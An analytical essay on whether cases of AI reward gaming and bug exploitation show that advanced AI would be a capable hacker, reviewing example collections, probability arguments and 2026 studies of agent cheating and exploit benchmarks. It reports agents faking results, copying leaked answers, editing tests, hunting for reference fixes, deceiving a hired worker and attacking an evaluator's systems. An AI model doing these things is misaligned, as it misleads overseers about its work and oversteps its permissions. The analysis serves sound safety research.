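The researchers' intentions seem the better guide, because an agent acts in the whole task they built and not only in the game inside it. But OpenAI's researchers didn't expect an agent to get a high score in CoastRunners without finishing the race, and if every unexpected result like this counted as a bug, nothing would count as reward gaming. A reasonable limit is to count only what the researchers took some step to prevent. The NetHack researchers used a checker to confirm that the agent had found the Oracle, and the agent passed the check without finding it, whereas nothing in CoastRunners checked whether the boat had finished.

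With this limit, the NetHack agent counts as exploiting a bug, and the StarCraft agents that left the battle do not, because nobody had tried to keep them in. The formal distinction implies the reverse, since the fault was in R for NetHack and in T for StarCraft. This classification fits the argument about hackers better, because many security systems do the same job as the NetHack checker. A login page, for example, has to decide from limited evidence whether someone is who they claim to be, and an attacker who fools it may never need to make any other part of the system malfunction.

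## How lists and arguments mix the two kinds

People who write about AI risk often take their examples from a few public collections, whose editors disagree about whether to separate reward gaming from bug exploitation. The distinction doesn't matter for some purposes, but if only bug exploitation is evidence about hacking, someone who counts every entry in a mixed list will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

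### How the collections sort their cases

Lehman and colleagues published what they believed was the first such collection in 2018. They asked for stories on mailing lists for evolutionary algorithm researchers, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which they sorted into four groups. Two of these roughly match the distinction between reward gaming and bug exploitation. A fitness function is an evolutionary algorithm's reward function, and "misspecified fitness functions" covers experiments where it measured the wrong thing. "Unintended debugging" covers experiments where evolution exploited a bug, such as the tic-tac-toe crash. The other two groups contain solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations or resembled something in nature, rather than faults.

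Lehman and colleagues sort their examples loosely in places. Their group on fitness functions includes a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which looks like exploiting a bug, since the physicists' model had failed to rule this out. The physicists patched the model, the algorithm broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The same group includes GenProg, a program that uses evolution to repair other programs. In one experiment, the researchers scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which they kept in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and to all the others. Deleting those files is more like an attack than much of what Lehman and colleagues call debugging.

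Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also started a list in 2018, but she put everything under one heading, specification gaming. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They count the training environment as part of the specification, so an agent that exploits a simulator bug has exploited a bad specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute the underlying problem to the designer's false assumption about how the simulated physics worked, rather than to the bug itself.

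Putting both kinds of mistake under one heading makes sense for people who design tasks, because they have to deal with both. Krakovna and colleagues even place specification gaming on a spectrum with solutions that people admire, such as Move 37, which surprised Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016. They say nobody has an objective way to tell where one ends and the other begins.

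Lehman and Krakovna both co-wrote the 2026 collection *AI Finds A Way*, which separates the two kinds again. Six of its 26 anecdotes are about exploiting rewards, six are about exploiting weaknesses in the environment, and the other 14 are in chapters on superhuman play, language models and science. Even so, Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy.

Their environment group also covers more than bug exploitation. It includes the evolved radio, which gamed its reward, and a simulated humanoid that broke no rule. Researchers had deliberately removed the rule that ends an attempt when the humanoid falls, to see what would happen. It fell over at once and learned to glide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The group also includes the language model GPT-4, which got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision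 impairment. The researchers testing GPT-4 had suggested hiring someone and provided the account, but the model came up with the lie itself.

One of the anecdotes most like hacking is in the chapter on science, so someone who reads only the chapter on reward hacking could easily miss it. It concerns FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems and other code checks the results. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier.

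### What one list contains

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list saved in 2024, has 62 entries. The newest is from 2021, so almost all involve agents that learned a single task.

A simple rule sorts most of the entries. A case is bug exploitation if the agent produced an effect that the makers of the game, simulator or model must have meant to rule out. It is reward gaming if the environment worked as intended and the fault lay in what earned the score, including when a person or a learned model misjudged the agent's behaviour. If the description fits both kinds or leaves the question open, the case is unclear. The rule gives:

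| Kind | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming | 32 | A football robot rewarded for touching the ball vibrates against it. A pancake-making robot throws the pancake as high as it can, to keep it off the ground for longer. |
| Bug exploitation | 21 | An agent about to lose a hockey game makes an opposing player vanish. Simulated creatures sink into the floor, which pushes them along. |
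| Unclear | 9 | A robot arm forces open a gripper that the researchers had disabled. A programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a reward, and a language model learns to write obscene text. |

Only about a third of the list is clearly bug exploitation. Even if all nine unclear cases were included, the share would rise to 48 percent, and reward gaming would still be slightly more common. Lehman and colleagues similarly thought that badly chosen scores were probably the most common way for evolutionary algorithms to surprise researchers.

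A few entries could have been classified the other way. Hide-and-seek is a single entry covering four tricks, and it counts as bug exploitation because most of them exploited the simulated physics. The agent that jumped off the pyramid in Q\*bert also counts as bug exploitation, because Lehman and colleagues, who include two of the three Freiburg researchers who reported it, call it a known bug. Its entry repeats the Freiburg researchers' original idea that the agent earned its lives back. If the classification followed the entry's wording, the totals would be 33 and 20.

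The 21 bug exploits are less varied than they first appear:

| Where the fault was | Entries |
|---|---|
| Simulated physics | 9 |
| Commercial video games | 6 |
| Other games and tasks built for research | 2 |
| Models trained to imitate an environment | 2 |
| Games or opponents that the agent crashed | 2 |

In the largest group, researchers had written or borrowed an approximate version of physics, and an optimizer found where the approximation failed. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that exploited his simulator in two ways. Some swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because the simulator calculated motion in steps and its errors built up when things moved fast. Others knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Both bugs arose because Sims needed a simulator that was fast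 and good enough rather than exact.

The collections also overlap. At least 17 of the 62 entries appear in Lehman and colleagues' collection, including nine of the 21 bug exploits. Of the 12 cases that Dharna and colleagues sort by kind, six were already on Krakovna's list. Someone who cites all three as separate evidence will therefore count many experiments twice.

### What writers use the cases to argue

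Mixing the two kinds does little harm if the conclusion is only that people find it hard to specify what they want. Rudner and Toner (2021) draw that conclusion in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They list four cases together: the circling boat, the tic-tac-toe crash, box surfing, and robots that wiggled up walls. The boat gamed its reward, while the others exploited software flaws. The robots came from the video game NERO. Players put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles, but the robots used a little-known bug in the game's engine to wiggle up the walls.

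Rudner and Toner conclude that machine learning will suit only narrow, tightly defined settings until designers can express their intentions better. They do not argue that AI will become good at hacking. They consider simulator bugs less relevant to policymakers because engineers usually notice them well before a system is released. They worry more about slow, subtle failures, such as a system that recommends extremist videos because those keep some users watching. Someone interested in hacking would give more weight to the simulator bugs.

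Krakovna and colleagues come closer to an argument about hacking. They imagine a traffic-management AI whose designers assume that the vehicle-routing software has no security vulnerabilities. A sufficiently clever agent might find one, just as the sliding robot found a flaw in its simulator. The robot is the right kind of example because it exploited a bug, but it shows only that designers make false assumptions without noticing. Whether an agent could find a vulnerability in real traffic software depends on how well engineers have secured that software, and the robot example provides no evidence about that.

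Dharna and colleagues suggest, based on their six environment cases, that typical constraints become less reliable as optimizers become more capable, and that a system will leave its sandbox, the closed space meant to contain it, whenever this achieves its goal. The six cases don't establish this. The radio, humanoid and CAPTCHA cases didn't involve a software bug, and none of the six compares a stronger optimizer with a weaker one. A few well-documented failures are enough to support the more modest claim they make elsewhere, that we cannot guarantee the safe deployment of AI that gets around its guardrails in creative ways.

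Some of the best-known arguments about unforeseen attacks don't use cases of trained agents. In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues from cryptography. He says that a secure system has to defeat every attack an opponent can think of, which is harder to achieve and to confirm than finding one bridge design that stands up.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a password program locked in a fortress. Its builder has proved mathematically that it answers only "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to any other. But the program checks each guess one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the correct first character takes slightly longer to fail. By measuring the delays, an attacker can find the first character, then the second, and so on, much as AFL built its image piece by piece. The attacker would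 have to repeat each guess many times, because other delays would hide such small differences. The builder's proof was correct but didn't cover how long the program took to answer.

Yudkowsky thinks that security against an opponent that surpasses us as much as we surpass mice may be impossible, so designers should try never to build an AI that wants to defeat their safeguards. His main example of such an AI is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that nobody could run. AIXI would rather seize its own reward signal than please the people who send it. Neither AIXI nor the fortress example depends on experiments with trained agents, so removing every case on Krakovna's list would not change his argument.

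The essay also says that the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, since a crash shows that the code can leave its intended limits. This rule is sensible for defenders, because they could lose much more by misjudging a dangerous bug than by fixing a harmless one. But it doesn't tell us what fraction of bugs an attacker could use, so it doesn't by itself make every game bug relevant.

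Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A chess novice can't foresee everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over. Yudkowsky adds that even this confidence could be misplaced, since an agent might use its transistors as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. A related entry, *strong uncontainability*, gives the example of someone from the 10th century, who could not have recognised in advance that many modern solutions would work.

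These are thought experiments about what we can foresee. The nearest real case, the evolved radio, was a circuit that gamed its reward, but it only received signals and did nothing to escape. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the risks of advanced AI, also mentions the radio, but only in passing, according to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*. A mention that brief can't support much of an argument about hacking.

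Schneier's essay on AI hackers comes closest to treating reward gaming as evidence about hacking, since none of its examples of surprising agents broke any code. People who count only bug exploitation would object to this. The writers who cite the most cases mainly draw conclusions about bad specifications. Yudkowsky argues most directly that we can't foresee a superhuman opponent's attacks, but his argument hardly depends on the cases. Mixing bug exploitation with reward gaming becomes a problem when someone takes a long list compiled to illustrate bad specifications and counts every entry as evidence about hacking.

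### How much the count can matter

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the error could be. Let the hypothesis be that superhuman AI will find attacks on well-built systems that no defender has imagined. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 percent, and considers each case 1.5 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the cases are independent, the new odds are:

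new odds = old odds × 1.5 × 1.5 × … (once for each case)

An odds value converts to a probability through odds / (1 + odds). Suppose the person has read about ten cases, of which four are bug exploitation and six are reward gaming:

| What counts as evidence | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten cases | 0.1 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 5.77 | 85% |
| Only the four bug exploits | 0.1 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 0.51 | 34% |
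| The four bug exploits, counted once | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 | 13% |

Someone who counts all ten cases becomes fairly confident in the hypothesis, while someone who counts only the bug exploits still thinks it is probably false, at 34 percent. Few people would say that reward gaming is no evidence at all. If each of the six reward-gaming cases were 1.05 times as likely under the hypothesis, the 34 percent would rise to about 40. The answer therefore depends much more on whether reward gaming counts as much as bug exploitation than on whether it counts at all.

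The last row applies if the four bug exploits share a cause. Suppose all four come from physics simulators, like nine of the 21 on Krakovna's list. We learn from the first case that researchers use inexact simulators and that optimizers find the errors. After that, we would expect to see more such cases whether or not AI will ever break into well-built systems, so they should hardly change the odds. Real cases lie between full independence and a single shared cause. For example, a bug in Q\*bert and an overflow in a landing simulator have less in common than two of Sims's creatures do.

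### Cases chosen because they are surprising

All three figures are probably too high, because the ten cases are not a random sample. Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as a "greatest hits", and they define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. Krakovna's list comes partly from examples submitted through a public form, and people don't submit cases where an agent learned its task without exploiting a bug.

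Suppose that researchers run 1,000 experiments. An agent does something worth listing in 3 percent of them if the hypothesis is true and in 2 percent if it is false, so each case is again 1.5 times as likely under the hypothesis. We would expect about 30 such cases if it is true and 20 if it is false. An editor then publishes the ten best. The chance of finding at least ten is over 99 percent either way, so the existence of a list of ten leaves the probability of the hypothesis at about 9 percent.

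A full record would be much more useful. If someone had followed all 1,000 experiments and found 30 cases, the odds would rise about ninefold and the probability to about 48 percent. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of the 30 cases would give a much larger increase, but it would ignore the 970 uneventful experiments, each of which counts slightly against the hypothesis.

Selection can also make such behaviour look rarer than it is. Lehman and colleagues explain that most of these incidents are never published, because researchers see them as frustrating distractions and simply fix the bug and carry on. Dharna and colleagues report that most experienced developers expect loopholes in most reward functions. The collections therefore leave out both the experiments where nothing odd happened and many where something did, so we can't use them to estimate how often optimizers find exploits.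 We also can't take the 32 to 21 split as the true ratio between the two kinds, because a robot that walks up a wall is more interesting to report than one that circles its target.

Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests of whether an AI would deceive or manipulate people, and looked for behaviour that appeared while researchers were trying to do something else. This makes their cases more informative, because we can usually rule out that somebody set up the situation to produce the result. The result may still have been picked because it was striking.

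Retelling a case can also leave out the defender's successes. Charles Ofria, who studies evolution using small self-copying programs, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system tested the new program in an isolated environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they saw them. Ofria then made the inputs random, like those outside the test. After that, the programs did the tasks that speed up copying, but only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards.

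The entry on Krakovna's list ends with the programs still getting around the test, but Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria eventually solved the problem. He tracked how fast each line of descent was copying itself and removed any program that was about to outpace its ancestors. Either way, the case shows that a simple search can adapt to a defence, which is relevant to hacking even though the case looks more like reward gaming.

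### When both kinds count

Most of these authors cite the cases to show misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues something other than what its designers wanted, and not to make a point about hacking. For that purpose, it makes little difference whether an agent circles a lagoon or slides through a wall, because in both cases it was optimizing hard for a score instead of doing the intended task. Krakovna and colleagues and Rudner and Toner therefore have good reason to mix the two kinds, and it would be unfair to accuse them of inflating the evidence for a claim they don't make.

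The reply also suggests a role for reward gaming in the argument about hackers. An AI that nobody has told to attack anything is dangerous in this way only if it would make an attack and the attack would work:

P(successful attack) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Reward gaming is some evidence about the first factor, since it shows that optimizers pursue a high score by means their designers would have objected to. Bug exploitation may be evidence about both. But the two factors multiply, so evidence about one can't make up for a low value of the other. If an AI had only a 1 percent chance of breaking into a particular hardened system, the probability of a successful attack could not exceed 1 percent, even if the AI were certain to try. If a person orders the attack, the first factor is already close to 1, so cases of reward gaming add almost nothing to the estimate.

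## What cheating by language-model agents adds

The agents in Q\*bert and hide-and-seek had to find a trick by chance before they could learn it. An agent built on a language model can read the task, the program it has to fix and sometimes the tests its work has to pass. It can reason about these before it acts, so it may find a way round the task on its first attempt. This weakens one of the sceptic's points, that agents find exploits only through enormous numbers of quick trials.

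*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks. In a typical example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model on some data and report the model's accuracy. It read the checker's code and saw that the checker looked for three numbers and a model file but never opened the file. It then made up plausible numbers and submitted them with an empty file. Among models that show their reasoning, 72 percent of cheating episodes included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut saved time.

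Here, cheating means getting credit for a task in a way that the people who set it did not want. A model being tested usually gets no reward for its score, so it isn't searching for reward as the Q\*bert algorithm was. The tests measure habits the model learned in training and how it responds to the situation it finds.

### Three types of cheating

| Type | Example | Does it need a bug? | Which view it supports |
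|---|---|---|---|
| Passing weak tests with a wrong solution | A program contains the answers to the visible tests instead of calculating them | No | Both kinds show the same ability |
| Reading an answer left within reach | An agent copies a published fix from the web | No | Both kinds show the same ability |
| Interfering with the checker, or using a flaw in the test software | An agent changes the code that scores it | Sometimes | Only bug exploitation resembles hacking, if the agent got past some protection |

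An agent that passes weak tests does much the same thing as the CoastRunners boat. The checker runs as its author wrote it but measures the wrong thing.

An agent doesn't need a bug to read an exposed answer either. In another of Thaman's tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain records. Instead, it listed the contents of its folder, found a file where the test software kept the correct answers, and copied them. This took two commands, while the honest method takes about eight. Any program could read the file, so nothing malfunctioned. The US standards institute NIST calls this solution contamination. NIST also reports that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent.

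Real attackers also look for passwords and backups left in the open, so someone who thinks exploiting bugs and gaming a flawed reward show the same ability can fairly count this behaviour as evidence. People who count only bug exploitation would exclude it because the agent did only what the system allowed.

Interfering with the checker looks most like hacking, but it doesn't always involve getting past a barrier. In *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), agents can easily edit the test files. An agent that does so has cheated without breaking any protection. Its edits would be much stronger evidence of hacking ability if the researchers had locked those files or kept them on a separate machine.

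*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an attempt of this stronger kind. AISI sets models hacking exercises with rules about which systems they may attack. One exercise was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which triggered a security alert. This was an attack on a real barrier, and it failed, though AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

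Such cases are a minority in Thaman's results. The most common kinds of cheating were faking or skipping intermediate steps (31 percent of episodes) and reading leaked answers (24 percent), so more than half of the episodes are little evidence about breaking software. Thaman also ran the tasks with added protections, including removing stray files, locking the scoring code and verifying each step. The share of runs with cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before (82.8 percent against 83.2). That fits the sceptical view that agents mostly exploit software nobody has defended. But these agents could usually do the tasks without cheating, so they had little reason to attack the new protections.

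### What reasoning training changes

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. Five don't involve programming. In one of these, a customer-service agent has to send each customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In two of the programming settings, one of the tests expects a wrong answer, so an agent can pass them all only by submitting incorrect code, though it can also choose to submit nothing.

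The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reasoning training. This training uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems, such as mathematics and coding tasks, after working through them at length. In every pair, the trained model cheated more, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, the cheating rate rose by 43 percent in non-programming settings and by 301 percent in programming settings. Thaman found an even larger gap between two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned its behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 percent.

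One explanation is that training on coding problems sometimes rewarded cheating, and the habit carried over. But the training also made the models more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that before this training, some models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat at all. The increase therefore reflects both a greater tendency to cheat and a greater ability to do so, although the researchers deliberately chose exploits that take little skill.

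The suite gives only limited support to the view that exploiting bugs and gaming a flawed reward show the same ability. It shows that models game office rules, not just code, but an agent can leave out a link without being good at finding flaws.

### Hidden answers and planted bugs

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted opportunities both to read exposed answers and to exploit bugs, so the two can be compared. Their agents played text versions of games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi, and could also look through a small simulated file system. In some games the file system contained a hidden file with the solution, and in others it contained the game's source code, including a planted flaw that an agent could use to win. The software recorded each time an agent opened the solution file or used the flaw.

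Each of 12 models played a series of three-game runs. On average, the models opened the solution file in 12.7 percent of runs and exploited the planted bug in 34.8 percent. The difference may be only because the bugs were easier to find, since the source code was in plain view and the solution was not.

Models that opened the file more often did not tend to exploit the bug more often, as they should have if one general tendency or ability lay behind both. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.01. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the file in 56.3 percent of runs and used the bug in 32 percent, while GPT-5.4 never opened the file but used the bug in 28 percent. This counts somewhat against the view that both kinds of cheating show the same ability, but the rates are rough because only five games had a planted bug and each model played each of them five times.

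Intent is also hard to establish from such records. An agent may open a hidden file while looking around, or unknowingly break the rules with a move that the faulty code accepts. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a similar test with shortcuts planted in data-science tasks, suggests that ignorance explains only part of the cheating. It classed 57.1 percent of runs by seven agents as cheating, and the agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Prompts that drew attention to validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

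Difficulty had a clearer effect. Most models cheated more when Roth and colleagues made their games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. In runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had opened the solution file once nearly always opened it again.

### Searching for the published fix

Many programming tests use real bugs that someone has since fixed. The fix is usually on the web and may also be in the repository, which stores the history of the program's code. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether agents would look for the fix even when there was nothing to find.

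Gui chose 20 hard tasks from three large projects: the Linux operating system, the video library FFmpeg and the compiler collection LLVM. Gui removed every later version of the code from the repositories, blocked internet access and gave the agents read-only access to files. Eight models attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Nearly all the models tried to recover a fix, and at least one did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. The agents typically began honestly and started searching for a fix when they got stuck. They looked first for later versions of the code, then in the repository's internal storage, where deleted versions can survive, and finally in the rest of the computer.

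DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for instance, reasoned that it was probably taking a benchmark built from an old copy of Linux, and that the fix might still be in the copy. It searched several places, found nothing and went back to the task.

These counts probably overstate the amount of cheating. Gui's most serious category, searching the wider computer, includes listing the installed software libraries, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. Gui accepts this explanation for one task, about a program that failed to build. An agent's stated plan to find the answer is better evidence of cheating than its commands alone.

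Gui calls the behaviour a "learned shortcut" that models pick up from training tasks that leak the answer, not a sign of intelligence. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, describes a model that learned such a shortcut. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, jumped by 20 percent over a weekend of training, to about 64 percent, because it had learned to find the reference solution in the repository's history. If most agents learned the behaviour this way, it is weaker evidence about future hackers, because repeating a method that training has rewarded doesn't require finding anything new.

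Claude Opus 4.8 made almost no such attempts in Gui's tests, and its only recorded search was on the task about the failed build. Gui concludes that recent Claude models have overcome a problem users had reported in earlier ones. But in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain studied the same model for the coding company Cursor and found that it had looked up the fix in 63 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved, usually on the public web. When Cursor blocked the web and removed the repository's history, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

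Both findings can be true. Cursor's agents had a working internet connection, and programmers look up existing fixes all the time, so the model may not have treated looking up a fix as forbidden. Jain also found that attempts became more common when the instructions told a model not to stop working. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and the same model can cheat in one test and not in another.

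Jain's figures also suggest that the model often looked up answers it didn't need. Tasks where it looked up the fix account for about 55 of its 87.1 points (63 percent), but blocking access lowered its score by only 14 points. If the block affected only those tasks, the model could have solved about three-quarters of them by itself.

### Willingness and skill

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes independent safety tests of AI models. One test measures how often agents cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these rates across 25 scenarios:

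| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, yet it cheated least. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, cheated in most of its runs. If cheating were a good measure of skill at breaking software, we would expect stronger models to cheat more.

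The figures make more sense if willingness to cheat and skill at cheating are separate quantities, like the two factors in the chance of a successful attack. A test that counts only successful cheating measures the product of the two.

An agent that successfully cheats in 0.8 percent of runs might try in 1 percent of runs and succeed in 80 percent of those, or try in 80 percent and succeed in 1 percent of those. A high rate is more informative, because an agent that successfully cheats in 62.8 percent of runs must try in at least 62.8 percent of runs and succeed in at least 62.8 percent of its attempts. But this shows skill only at the kind of cheating in the test, which may be easy. A test that also counts failed attempts measures willingness to cheat and provides almost no evidence of skill.

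Other studies also find little connection between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks (88.5 and 87.9 percent), but Claude never cheated, while o3 cheated in 11.8 percent of runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating is about 0.26, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking exercises, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Rogero reports mixed results. One study found more cheating among more capable models, except in OpenAI's GPT series. Another found the same, except among Claude models, and a third found less cheating among more capable models.

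Willingness can also change while skill stays the same. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a test in which an agent can use a safe tool that keeps failing or a harmful one that works. o3 chose the harmful tool 2.2 percent of the time without pressure, 10.5 percent under the greatest pressure, and 40.3 percent when the tool also had a harmless-sounding name. The instructions still explained what the tool would do, and the model was no better at using it, so only its willingness can have changed.

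### What a low rate says about ability

Someone worried about superhuman hackers can reply that low cheating rates reflect training against cheating rather than a lack of ability. They are right that the rates don't measure ability. AISI itself thinks a model's cheating depends heavily on how its developers trained it, including their efforts to make it behave as intended. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives another reason not to treat a low rate as inability. The researchers used reinforcement learning to try to teach Qwen models to cheat on coding problems, and the models learned very slowly unless the instructions explicitly asked them to look for exploits.

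The reply supports the distinction between willingness and skill, because it depends on training being able to lower a model's willingness to cheat without lowering its skill. But anyone who attributes GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate to training, and so doesn't take it as evidence that the model would be a poor hacker, can't then take Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate as evidence that it would be a good one.

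Training may not be the whole explanation. Strong models may also cheat less because they find the tasks easy. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without adding opportunities to cheat, lengthening the typical honest solution from 12 steps to 23. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. Claude Opus 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0 to 1.2 percent and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9 to 22.3 percent, although any one of the small increases could be chance. Gui's agents also searched for fixes mostly on the hardest problems. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks that it can solve honestly about half the time. But ease can't be the only factor, since Claude Opus 4.8 looked up many fixes that it apparently could have worked out itself.

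A skilled model might also cheat in ways that the test misses. Thaman's software uses fixed rules to detect cheating and could overlook a new method, and AISI warns that more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect. Asking the models is not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit to cheating when AISI asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A low measured rate therefore can't rule out that GPT-6.2 Astra hides its cheating, though none of this evidence shows that it does.

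Researchers could separate the two quantities by giving a model the same flawed tasks twice. The first time, it would get ordinary instructions. The second time, they would tell it that the exercise is a security test and that it should exploit any flaw it can find. If the model follows the second set of instructions, its success rate measures its skill, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of its willingness:

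willingness ≈ cheating rate with ordinary instructions / success rate when told to exploit flaws

Suppose a model cheats in 0.8 percent of ordinary runs. If it succeeds in 80 percent of the runs where it has permission to cheat, it is skilled at cheating but willing to do it only about 1 percent of the time. If it succeeds in only 1 percent of those runs, it is willing about 80 percent of the time but bad at cheating. The same experiment on hardened software would be more relevant to the argument about superhuman hackers, because fooling a test script may take far less skill than the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems, apparently to cheat on a test.

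## Evidence from attacks on real software

In 2026, researchers began to measure hacking skill directly on a large scale by having AI models attack real programs and counting how often they succeeded. The results are much better evidence about AI hackers than any game provides, but most come from software with ordinary coding errors. The remaining flaws in the best-built systems may be more like a badly written reward than like those errors.

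### Turning a known flaw into an attack

Many flaws do nothing worse than crash a program until someone works out how to use them. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, tested whether AI agents can do this work. Their benchmark has 898 problems, each built from a real flaw that developers have since fixed. Ordinary programs such as FFmpeg supplied 520 of the flaws, Chrome's JavaScript engine V8 supplied 185, and the kernel of the Linux operating system, the core that controls everything else, supplied 193. Each problem works as follows:

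1. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix.
2. It has two hours to attack a copy of the program running elsewhere, and it can reset that copy whenever an attempt goes wrong.
3. The copy guards a randomly generated secret, which the agent can read only by running code with powers it should not have. The agent must submit the secret.
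4. Another AI model reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent used the assigned flaw. Experts judged 58 attempts themselves, and the two models used as judges agreed with them on 58 and 56.

Modern systems also have general defences that make any flaw harder to use. One places a program's contents at random positions in memory, so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. V8 has a sandbox that confines the damage to the memory holding a web page's own data. Wang and colleagues switched such defences off for their main runs. They then switched them on and repeated only the attempts that had succeeded:

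| Target | Claude Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520) | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 (185) | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel (193) | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All (898) | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

In May, the standard defences stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82 percent of GPT-5.5's. Only three of GPT-5.4's 54 successful exploits still worked, and none of the four weaker models' did. With the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on at least 5 percent of all 898 problems and GPT-5.5 on at least 2 percent. The true rates could be higher because neither model could retry the problems it had failed.

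A real attacker would also have more freedom than these agents, because an attacker can choose the easiest flaw. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 problems and GPT-5.5 in 210, but 69 of Mythos Preview's successes and 90 of GPT-5.5's did not count because the agent had used a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases, it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another. That judgment may often have been right, since nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable.

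Newer models score much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4 percent for that model and 30.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built for security work, reached 48.5 percent, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*. These scores aren't directly comparable with the results from May. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* reports that OpenAI measured GPT-5.5 at 25.95 percent, almost twice the 13.4 percent that Wang and colleagues found, so the conditions must have differed. The benchmark's standard runs also have the defences off, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, so 48.5 percent is not a success rate against defended software.

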